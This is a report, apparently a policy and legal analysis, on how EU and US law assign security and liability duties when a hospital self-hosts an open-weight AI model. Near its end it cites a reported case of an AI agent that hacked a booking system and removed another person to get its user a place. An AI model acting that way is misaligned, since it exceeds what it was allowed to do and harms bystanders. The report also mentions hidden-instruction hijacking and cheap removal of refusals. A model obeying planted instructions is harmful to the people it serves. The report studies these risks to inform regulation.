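Its findings on AI are more relevant to the hospital's choice. In 2026 more than a fifth of the organisations had suffered a breach aimed at their AI systems. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were a compromised API, application or plug-in and a misconfiguration of the cloud environment that the AI ran in, according to IDM's *IBM Finds AI Reshaping Breach Economics*. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that 29% of AI security incidents a year earlier involved a vendor's AI delivered as a hosted service, compared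 with 19% for a vendor's AI on the customer's premises. Hosted AI is probably far more common than local AI, so we would expect it to account for more incidents even if the two were equally safe.

### Four conditions for sharing responsibility

It is tempting to apply the cloud's shared responsibility model to open-weight models, with the developer taking the provider's place. But the provider of a hosted service can do its share of the work because of four things that a developer may lack:

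- a contract with the customer, which can set out the tasks and what happens if someone neglects them
- control at run time, meaning the ability to block a request or shut down an account
- sight of use, so that it can notice an intrusion or misuse
- power to patch, meaning the ability to repair the running system

In 2023, Microsoft had contracts with its business customers, ran the login system, could search logs that customers couldn't see, and cancelled the stolen signing key for everyone at once. Snowflake also had a contract with each customer, could see logins across all of them, and could change what a login required.

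| Party | Contract with the hospital | Control at run time | Sight of use | Power to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its retention terms | Yes |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Usually only a licence | No | No | Can release a new version but not install it |
| Maintainer of serving software | Usually only a licence, unless the hospital pays for support | No | Usually no | Can write a fix but not normally install it |
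| Integrator that has handed over the system | Yes, but its duties may have ended | No | No | No |
| Integrator with a maintenance contract | Yes | As far as its access allows | As far as its access allows | Yes |

The developer can't control the model while it runs or see how it is used, so it could not notice or stop the billing clerk's fake invoices. The licence may forbid fraud, but the developer can't enforce that term until it learns about the fraud. So the analogy with a cloud provider doesn't work for anything that happens after the download.

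The developer still has some responsibility. All four conditions concern a running system, but the developer made its most important choices during training, when only it could influence how well the model would refuse harmful requests or resist hidden instructions. The developer is more like a car maker than a cloud company here, because a car maker designs the brakes even though it doesn't control how people drive.

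Ollama's maintainer is somewhat closer to a cloud provider because its fixes can reach every installation, and automatic updates would bring it closer still. Like Snowflake, it also chooses the defaults, but only Snowflake could enforce a new default on existing customers.

People harmed by flawed software can sometimes sue its maker even if they have no contract with it. In October 2024, a federal court in California let a negligence claim proceed against Accellion, whose file-transfer software allegedly had security flaws that exposed personal data. The court found it plausible that Accellion owed the affected consumers a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed consumers duty of care* (2024). Accellion sold a security product, though, and a court might expect less of volunteers who publish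 free software.

An integrator's responsibility depends on the date and the contract. During the weekend test, the integrator had a contract and full control of the server, so its position was much like a cloud provider's. A month after handover, it may have no access, and the hospital is responsible for any flaw published then unless the contract includes maintenance. Hospitals could easily miss this change because the same firm's name is still on the paperwork. The contract should state when patching and monitoring pass to the hospital and name the person there who will take charge of them.

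A party can meet all four conditions and still not be held liable. Amazon had a contract with Capital One and could change its own credential service, but Capital One paid the fine. The conditions identify who could have acted, which is only part of deciding who was to blame.

### Whether self-hosting is safer than a hosted service

The breach record does not show whether cloud hosting or self-hosting is safer. Verizon and IBM count breaches without counting the organisations that avoided them, and neither publishes a breach rate for self-hosted models. The four cases are famous because they were large or set a precedent, so they are a poor guide to the average risk.

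A failure at a provider can affect many customers at once, whereas a hospital's own mistake usually affects only that hospital and its patients. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 hospitals all use one provider, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer. In another country, 1,000 hospitals run their own servers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach each year. The expected number of breached hospitals is 10 a year in both countries. But in the first country, in most years no hospital is breached, and when a breach happens, it exposes all 1,000 at once. A health ministry has reason to fear that more, even though each hospital faces the same risk in either country.

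The odds are probably not equal in practice. Large providers attract skilled attackers, including governments, because one key can open thousands of accounts. A foreign intelligence service may have little interest in a regional hospital's discharge letters, but criminals who search the internet for open servers can find the hospital's server without targeting it. Stolen passwords also work on local systems, so a hospital that lets staff log in to its own model with only a password has the same weakness that let attackers steal data from Snowflake's customers.

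One advantage of self-hosting is that the hospital can record every request without buying a better licence. It would not have to ask a provider for evidence after a break-in, as the Commerce Department did, but it would still need analysts like the State Department's to read the logs. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Daftari that hosting a model locally "doesn't necessarily give you meaningful control over the technology".

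Most small organisations would probably be safer from ordinary criminals with a well-configured hosted service, given the slow patching in Verizon's data and the skill the State Department needed to spot the intruders. A large hospital with a system like Bonn's could plausibly do as well as a provider, and a stolen Microsoft key would not expose its letters.

European regulators already receive breach notifications from firms that host their own systems and from firms that use hosted ones. If they added a question to the notification form about which kind of system was affected, and separately surveyed how many firms use each kind, they could calculate the breach rates that Verizon and IBM cannot supply.

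## How AI, product and contract law divide duties today

A party that could have prevented a harm does not always have a legal duty to do so. In the EU, three recent laws create such duties. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and a new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products.

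Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 and 2028. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose AI models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties on developers of general-purpose models (developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market) |
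| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited flaws |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
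| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk products such as medical devices |

### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

The AI Act calls an organisation a "provider" if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider of an open-weight model is its developer, even if another company runs the repository where people download it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a language model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

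According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to firms that build the model into AI systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

None of these duties requires the model to refuse harmful requests or resist hidden instructions. A developer that releases the weights under a free and open-source licence is also exempt from the two documentation duties. To qualify, it must publish basic information about the model's capabilities, limitations and use, so a hospital would still have that information.

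The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and the Commission lists limits of that kind among those that disqualify a licence. A hospital that builds on Llama may therefore be entitled to more documentation than one that builds on a model whose licence qualifies.

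A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission won't accept safeguards added by the developer as a reason to remove a model from this class.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for the model in University Hospital Bonn's trial, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. A powerful open-weight model can therefore stay under the threshold, leaving its provider with only the copyright and training-data duties unless the Commission designates the model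 as posing systemic risk.

A hospital should check that the developer offers the model in the EU. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the EU. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another firm builds the model into a system there, the Commission considers the second firm the model's provider. That firm would have to produce a summary of training data it has never seen, and it would be using the model without permission.

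### When a firm that changes a model becomes its provider

The act does not specify what kind of change creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission says a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

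The hospital that trained a model on 14,479 physicians' letters can serve as an example. Assume that each letter is 1,000 tokens long, that the training went through them three times, and that the model has 8 billion parameters and originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's smaller Llama 3 model did:

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
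- Hospital's training: 6 × 8 billion × 43 million = about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The hospital would need over 100,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If it could neither determine nor estimate the original compute, the Commission would instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and the hospital would be far below both. Connecting the model to a document store doesn't change the weights, so GvW's *What you need to know when self-hosting LLMs* (2025) concludes that doing so does not by itself make a firm a provider.

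A firm that crosses the threshold generally has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

The compute test saves small firms from paperwork they could not reasonably complete. But compute is a poor measure of safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and deliberately removing them also takes little compute. In theory, the Commission could still find that a firm that did this had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but its guidelines give no example of such a case.

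### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, who must manage its risks, document it, build in logging, make it accurate and secure, and assess whether it complies before anyone uses it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, an organisation that puts a system into service under its own name for its own use also counts as a provider. A hospital can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of the same system.

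Whether the letter summariser is high-risk depends on two lists. One covers uses such as recruitment and emergency triage. The other covers products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Software often counts as a medical device if it informs decisions about treatment, but not if it only stores or forwards letters. Software that summarises letters for a doctor to read before prescribing may or may not count, depending largely on the purpose its maker declares.

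If the summariser is not high-risk, the act requires little of the hospital beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. However, staff can make that classification less certain by using the summariser in new ways. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) imagines a company that gives every employee a general AI assistant. The HR department then uses it to summarise and compare job applicants' CVs. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this would make the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The hospital would face the same question if its HR staff pasted CVs into the letter summariser.

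Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of another company's AI system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. When the firm puts its name on the system, a contract can allocate the duties differently. The original provider must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

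Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the supplier of an AI model. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* repeats this exemption and merely encourages the makers of such tools to document them well.

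Article 53 may exempt the developer of an open-weight model from documenting it for system builders, but the developer may still need a written agreement with each builder of a high-risk system. Hardly any developer could negotiate with everyone who downloads its weights. A developer could argue that its licence is the written agreement, but ordinary licences don't promise testing access or help. The Digital Omnibus made failure to meet the agreement duty punishable by fines, so developers and hospitals have reason to want clearer guidance before the rules apply.

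The deployer's duties are more practical. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk
- report serious incidents to the provider and then to the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
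- tell employees before they become subject to a high-risk system at work.

University Hospital Bonn stores chats for no more than 30 days. If a system like Bonn's counted as high-risk, the hospital might have to keep a record of events for longer while still deleting the patients' text.

High-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install a summariser in 2027 and use it for years without these duties if nobody significantly changed its design.

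### A misuse rule with separate duties

The act divides duties over misuse most explicitly in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A provider may not release a system intended to produce such material. It also may not release one that lacks reasonable safeguards if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification. The EU's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to produce such material.

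The duty depends partly on how a provider releases its system. When judging which corrective measures are reasonable, the EU considers that a provider that publishes an open-source system has fewer options than one that runs a web service, which can watch for misuse and correct it. A deployer that uses an unsafe system for a lawful purpose does not violate the ban, even if it never adds a filter. No equally specific rule covers the billing clerk's fake invoices.

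### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving carelessness. The claimant generally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume these things if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one names software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

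Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses.

| What happens at the hospital | Coverage for the person or organisation harmed |
|---|---|
| A defective summary leaves out a drug allergy, and a patient becomes seriously ill | Covered |
| A software defect exposes a patient's letter, and the patient develops a recognised psychological illness | Covered |
| The same leak embarrasses a patient but does not make them ill | Not covered, though the GDPR can provide compensation |
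| A patient pays one of the clerk's fake invoices | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial |
| An intruder destroys the hospital's records | The hospital cannot claim |

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a free tool are therefore not liable under it. But if a company builds the tool into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the tool as well as in the rest of the product.

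This exclusion does not clearly cover open-weight models. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service may be acting commercially. Courts may also have to decide whether a file of weights is software, because the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

Manufacturers can remain liable for problems that arise after the sale if they control the software's updates and fail to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. But the owner decides whether to install an update, so if a hospital ignored an available one for six months, a patient would have a weaker claim against the manufacturer and would have to rely more on a claim against the hospital. A hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.

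In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove. National contract and negligence law therefore still governs most losses outside the directive, including the money patients lost to the clerk.

### Reporting flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

When a software manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, the Cyber Resilience Act gives it 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

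These rules came too late for the Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482, but they might not have helped anyway, because the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and nobody had confirmed an attack when this one became public. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the flaws they fix, including their severity. An update like Ollama's, whose release notes didn't mention security, would then probably break the law if the maintainer counted as a manufacturer.

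Manufacturers will also have to ship products with secure default settings and, in most cases, provide security updates for at least five years. When they build in third-party components, including free ones, they must check those components with due care.

The act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking the act. The reporting duty probably starts only in December 2027, because the article that creates it does not apply until then.

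The non-profit PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, looks like a steward. Ollama is harder to classify because the company that maintains it gives the program away but sells access to larger models in its cloud. The act treats using free software to sell other services as a possible sign of commercial activity, so a regulator might classify the company as a manufacturer. An individual who maintains a free tool without making money from it has no duties under the act.

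Most purely hosted services fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The NIS2 directive, a separate EU law on network security, requires cloud companies and large hospitals to manage security risks and report significant incidents. A hospital with 2,000 staff would generally have its own NIS2 duties wherever it ran the model.

### Licences and indemnities

The licences for most open-weight models and serving software offer the user almost no legal protection. Ollama and DeepSeek-R1 use the MIT licence, while vLLM and gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licences provide the software or model "as is" and exclude liability as far as the law allows. If a flaw in Ollama exposed a hospital's patient letters, the hospital would have little chance of recovering its costs under the licence.

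The Llama 3 licence goes further and requires users to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) if a third party makes a claim related to their use of the model. If a patient sued Meta over the hospital's summary, Meta could ask the hospital to pay. GvW also warns that a licensee that breaks the Llama terms may have to delete the model and stop using it, which would disrupt a hospital whose doctors rely on it.

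These clauses bind the hospital but not its patients. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a disclaimer mainly determines which company ends up paying.

Hosted services offer some protection. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would defend eligible business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These promises have conditions. Microsoft, for example, has required customers of its Azure OpenAI service to keep certain filters and other safeguards in place, so a customer who removes them to get fewer refusals may lose the protection.

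A hospital's largest risks are leaked letters and harmful summaries, and a copyright indemnity covers neither. Providers' standard terms usually cap their other liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. A hospital that pays €50,000 a year might recover no more than that after a leak that cost it millions, unless it negotiated a higher cap. Still, the hospital can enforce the security commitments in its contract and has a company to claim against.

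A firm that self-hosts can buy similar protection. In 2024 Red Hat began including support and an intellectual-property indemnity for IBM's open-weight Granite models with its AI software. A small clinic without a lawyer or security team might find such a subscription more useful than downloading the model for free.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so many claims would rest on negligence law, which varies by state. A patient would have to prove that a party owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the clerk's victims could have trouble suing the hospital.

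Product liability can be stricter, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character Technologies over its chatbot, which a teenager had used before his suicide. It also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Plaintiffs could try a similar claim against the developer of an open-weight model, though the developer could reply that it did not help build the system.

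States have passed narrower laws. California requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Since January 2026 it has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including hospitals that run their own models, from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California hospitals must also label AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. None of these laws requires a hospital to filter what its staff ask a model.

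Sector regulators cover other parts of the problem. The health department enforces security rules for patient data, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates some software that informs medical decisions. The Federal Trade Commission has treated poor data security as an unfair business practice, but it has limited authority over non-profit hospitals.

### Three versions of the hospital

Suppose the hospital group is in the EU and puts its summariser into service in 2029, when all these rules apply. It could build the whole system, buy it from an integrator, or build it around an open-weight model that a cloud company hosts.

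| | Hospital installs everything | Integrator sells the system under its own name | Cloud company hosts the model and hospital builds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the system under the AI Act | Hospital | Integrator | Hospital |
| Deployer under the AI Act | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Who could be liable to an injured patient under the Product Liability Directive | Possibly the hospital | Integrator | Possibly the hospital, and the cloud company if its service was defective |
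| Who must handle software flaws | Hospital under NIS2; maintainer if it counts as a manufacturer | Integrator for its product | Cloud company for its service; hospital for its own software |
| Contract the hospital can enforce | Usually only licences | Contract with the integrator | Contract with the cloud company |

**The hospital installs it.** EU medical-device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without outside approval. The conditions include having a quality management system and justifying why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. A medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs outside approval, so a summariser that the hospital made for itself might not be high-risk. The same software would probably be high-risk if an integrator sold it as a medical device. The hospital may therefore have fewer AI Act duties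 than a specialist integrator, despite having less experience of building software.

The Product Liability Directive counts those who make a product for their own use as manufacturers, but it applies only when they first use the product as part of a commercial activity. It is unclear how this would apply to a public hospital. Patients could still sue over careless treatment, and the hospital could rarely recover the damages it pays from the model's developer or Ollama's maintainer.

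*Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text on an EU website, notes that being able to change an open-source model is of little use without expertise. In this version, no supplier has a duty to provide that expertise.

An integrator that installs the system and sells it under its own name is the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. It is liable for defects in the model and serving software it built in, including free components. The hospital must still oversee and monitor the system and follow the instructions.

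The result changes if the integrator builds the system for the hospital to use under the hospital's name. Under the AI Act, an organisation that has such a system developed for it counts as the provider, so the hospital could take on these duties without writing any code. Calling the integrator a "technology partner" in the contract wouldn't settle which of them is the provider.

The Cyber Resilience Act also lets the parties agree to different terms on secure defaults and free updates for a tailor-made product, so the hospital should check for such a clause before signing. If the summariser is a medical device, medical-device law governs its security instead.

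**A cloud company hosts the model.** The developer remains the model's provider under the AI Act, and the cloud company is a supplier. The hospital is still the provider of the summariser because it assembled the system. If the cloud company charges for access, it is acting commercially, so it can't rely on the directive's exclusion for free software even if the model's licence is open source.

The hospital also has a contract with a company that can patch the server. The hospital should check whether the cloud company's copyright indemnity covers open-weight models from other developers, because some indemnities name particular models or services.

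### Harms that no party has a duty to prevent

No one in these three versions has a clear legal duty to stop the clerk from writing fake invoices. The developer does not have to train the model to refuse such requests, and the hospital does not have to install a guard model. The GDPR's security duty protects patients' data, but the clerk could write a convincing invoice without looking at a patient's record. A court might find that the hospital supervised the clerk badly, but that would depend on national law and come after the patients had paid.

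Firms that publish fine-tuned models can also avoid most duties. In Li and colleagues' test, one medical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave far more unsafe answers than the original. A firm that fine-tunes such a model almost certainly uses less than a third of the compute used to train the original, so the Commission wouldn't normally consider the firm the provider. Meta's documentation describes the original model, and a firm that publishes only weights, not a finished system, may not have to document the change or warn anyone that the new version refuses unsafe requests less reliably.

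A developer may discover after release that a particular hidden instruction reliably hijacks its model. If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, the AI Act does not clearly require the developer to warn the people who downloaded it. The Cyber Resilience Act might require this, but only if the weights count as software and the developer counts as a manufacturer. A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but they might not alert a hospital that runs the model.

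Volunteers who maintain free software for running AI models have no duty to fix it or announce its flaws. A hospital that buys the software through an integrator has a manufacturer to do this work, but a hospital that installs it without one does not.

Other harms come from how systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The first vendor retrains its system, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but changes the meaning of its scores. The ward system may then miss patients who are deteriorating, although nobody has changed it. Each vendor may have complied with the AI Act, and Schnurr considers it an open question how to divide responsibility for the combined result.

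## Arguments about how responsibility should be divided

People who want to close the gaps in current law disagree about who should be responsible for safety. Some would assign responsibility to the deployer, some to the developer, and some to the maintainer or integrator. Others would divide it and have a regulator set the minimum requirements. These positions reflect a disagreement about whether responsibility should go to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, whoever made it possible, or whoever chose to take the risk.

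### The cheapest cost avoider

Many economists see accident law as a way to keep down the combined cost of injuries and precautions, as Harvard University's *legal theory* explains. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) turned this idea into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. The court decides which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party then pays, whether or not it was careless.

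Negligence law makes people pay for harm only if they were careless. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests differ. A maintainer can add a login to its serving software, switched on by default, for €200,000. The software has 20,000 deployers, and each could add a login itself for €500:

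- Cost if the maintainer does it: €200,000, once
- Cost if every deployer does it: 20,000 × €500 = €10 million

The maintainer can do the job for a fiftieth of the price, and would still be cheaper if it had only 401 deployers.

Suppose a server without a login has a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs €100,000. The expected loss is €1,000 a year, so a deployer that doesn't spend €500 on a login is careless under Hand's formula. The maintainer is careless under it too, because its €200,000 could prevent expected losses of up to €20 million a year. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, only the maintainer is responsible. A default login also protects deployers who forget to add one. If deployers must add logins themselves and one in ten never does, the other 18,000 spend €9 million and 2,000 servers stay open.

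The real costs could also include adapting existing programs. Snowflake's customers, for example, had programs that logged in automatically, and a new login requirement threatened to break them. If 4,000 of the deployers each had to spend €300 on adapting such programs, the total cost of the default would rise to €1.4 million, still about a seventh of €10 million.

A bigger difficulty is that the cheapest cost avoider may have no money. Volunteers who give their software away cannot easily find €200,000. The deployers would gain if each paid €10 towards the work, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A foundation or public fund could pay for the work instead, and the maintainer would still do it.

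According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo objects that courts cannot reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider, because technology keeps changing and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. This is a serious problem when two parties' costs are close, but it matters less for the login, because a court could overestimate the deployers' costs tenfold and still reach the right answer.

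The deployer should decide which staff may open which records. The maintainer doesn't know that one secretary works in oncology and another left in March. To find out, it would have to study 20,000 organisations and see a good deal of personal data. The maintainer can still make the job easier. If each deployer spends €3,000 on setting permissions by hand, a €300,000 tool that cut this to €1,000 would save the 20,000 deployers €40 million in total. Somebody at each organisation would still have to decide which permissions to enter.

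### What each party could have done

Cost is a poor guide to blame. Most people accept that nobody is to blame for failing to do what they could not do. By this rule, the developer isn't to blame for failing to block the clerk's requests on a server it cannot reach, and the hospital isn't to blame for what the developer put in the training data.

The rule has a well-known limit. People can be responsible for what they could not prevent if they could have avoided the situation. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame the driver for getting into the car. This limit applies to developers that release weights they cannot recall and to clinics that install servers they cannot secure.

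When several parties could have acted, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about governments in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Thompson argued that each official is still responsible for their own contribution, and that how responsible they are depends on what they knew and how free they were to act differently.

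In the weekend test, the integrator, a hospital manager and the maintainer could each probably have prevented the theft. The manager's refusal to pay for a security review does not make the integrator any less careless, because blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out. A court still has to divide the compensation among the parties, because that total is fixed.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extend the problem from people in one organisation to chains of organisations that supply each other with data and software. Each organisation can usually see those it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further along the chain, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". It makes risks hard to assess because a model's developers often don't know how customers use it, and the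 customers don't know how it was made. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about hosted services. Self-hosting lets the hospital see more, because it can test its own copy of the model as often as it likes, but the developer sees less.

### The case for holding the deployer responsible

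A firm that self-hosts chooses the model, decides which data and tools to connect, and can switch the system off. It also gets most of the benefit. If people should be responsible for the risks they choose and control, the firm should be responsible for the harm its system causes.

Some people think only the firms that apply a model should be held responsible. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the models underneath. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that, in securities law, a broker using a general AI model can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer, because the broker has a compliance team and knows the rules of its trade.

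Cobbe and colleagues object that this can make firms answer for work they had no part in. Under an early draft of the EU's AI Act, they argued, a customer that put an AI service to a new purpose could become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested it. The customer could not comply and might be tempted to pretend that it had. The final act requires the system's original provider to help in such cases, but a customer such as a hospital still cannot fix problems in how the model was trained.

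Users may also not learn about risks that their suppliers create. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may keep these risks confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they exist. Some risks appear only when a user combines several suppliers' technologies. Without reducing the user's responsibility, the paper would also make others in the supply chain responsible, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

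The argument from choice and control therefore works well for logins, permissions, updates and staff supervision, which the hospital controls from day to day. It works badly when a model obeys hidden instructions because its developer never trained it to resist them, though the hospital still decided whether the model could change patients' records.

### Whether lack of expertise is an excuse

Courts have long been unsympathetic to defendants who plead lack of skill, as a clinic with one IT technician might if it failed to secure a server. Roman jurists counted lack of skill as a form of fault. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to excuse a man whose badly built hayrick caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages, even if he had used his best judgement. Like the neighbour, patients whose letters the clinic stores have not agreed to bear the risk of someone else's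 lack of skill.

The choice to self-host could itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951) against Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argues that negligence law covers how carefully people carry out a dangerous activity but not their decision to take it up. In that case, a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman on the road. The club won because balls so rarely reached the road, but Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that people should not play cricket at all where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan is writing about companies that release AI models, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a clinic's decision to self-host.

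On this reasoning, a firm is negligent to self-host if it knew or should have known that it lacked the skills, a failure could seriously hurt people, and it had a safer, affordable option that met its legal duties. Many clinics have such an option, since hosted services will sign contracts for health data. A clinic could also pay an integrator to maintain the server. A clinic that did neither and put an unprotected server online would struggle to defend itself by saying that security was too difficult.

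Deployers can still have honest excuses. In March 2026, no ordinary deployer could have known about the Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482. A clinic that hired a reputable integrator, paid for maintenance and asked sensible questions has done most of what its patients could expect. It might also cite CNIL's advice to favour local systems for personal data, although CNIL recommended secure ones.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) discuss a "duty to inquire" that would make these expectations clearer. Users of open AI would have to take precautions in proportion to the risk of their use, such as reading the model card and any notices about flaws. A student summarising lecture notes would have to do very little, while a hospital would have to do much more. Nobel and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could discourage adoption, and that users cannot inspect the parts of a system that its makers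 keep closed.

### The case for holding the developer responsible

The clerk could not use the model to write convincing letters if the developer had not released it. The developer trained and tested the model, so it knows more about its weaknesses than any hospital does. Because a developer cannot recall weights, the release is its last chance to prevent harm. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article Özcan co-wrote, warns that without better standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

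Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that liability would give developers a financial reason to look for problems before release. The article describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user had no obvious reason to expect this, but a developer can test how its model behaves when it meets an obstacle.

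The strength of this argument depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model caused no matter how careful the developer had been. Ramakrishnan thinks this would go too far. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. In the other, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The original developer would have to pay in both cases, although it had done nothing unreasonable. The billing clerk's letters are much like the first example, since a model that writes good letters can also write good fraudulent ones.

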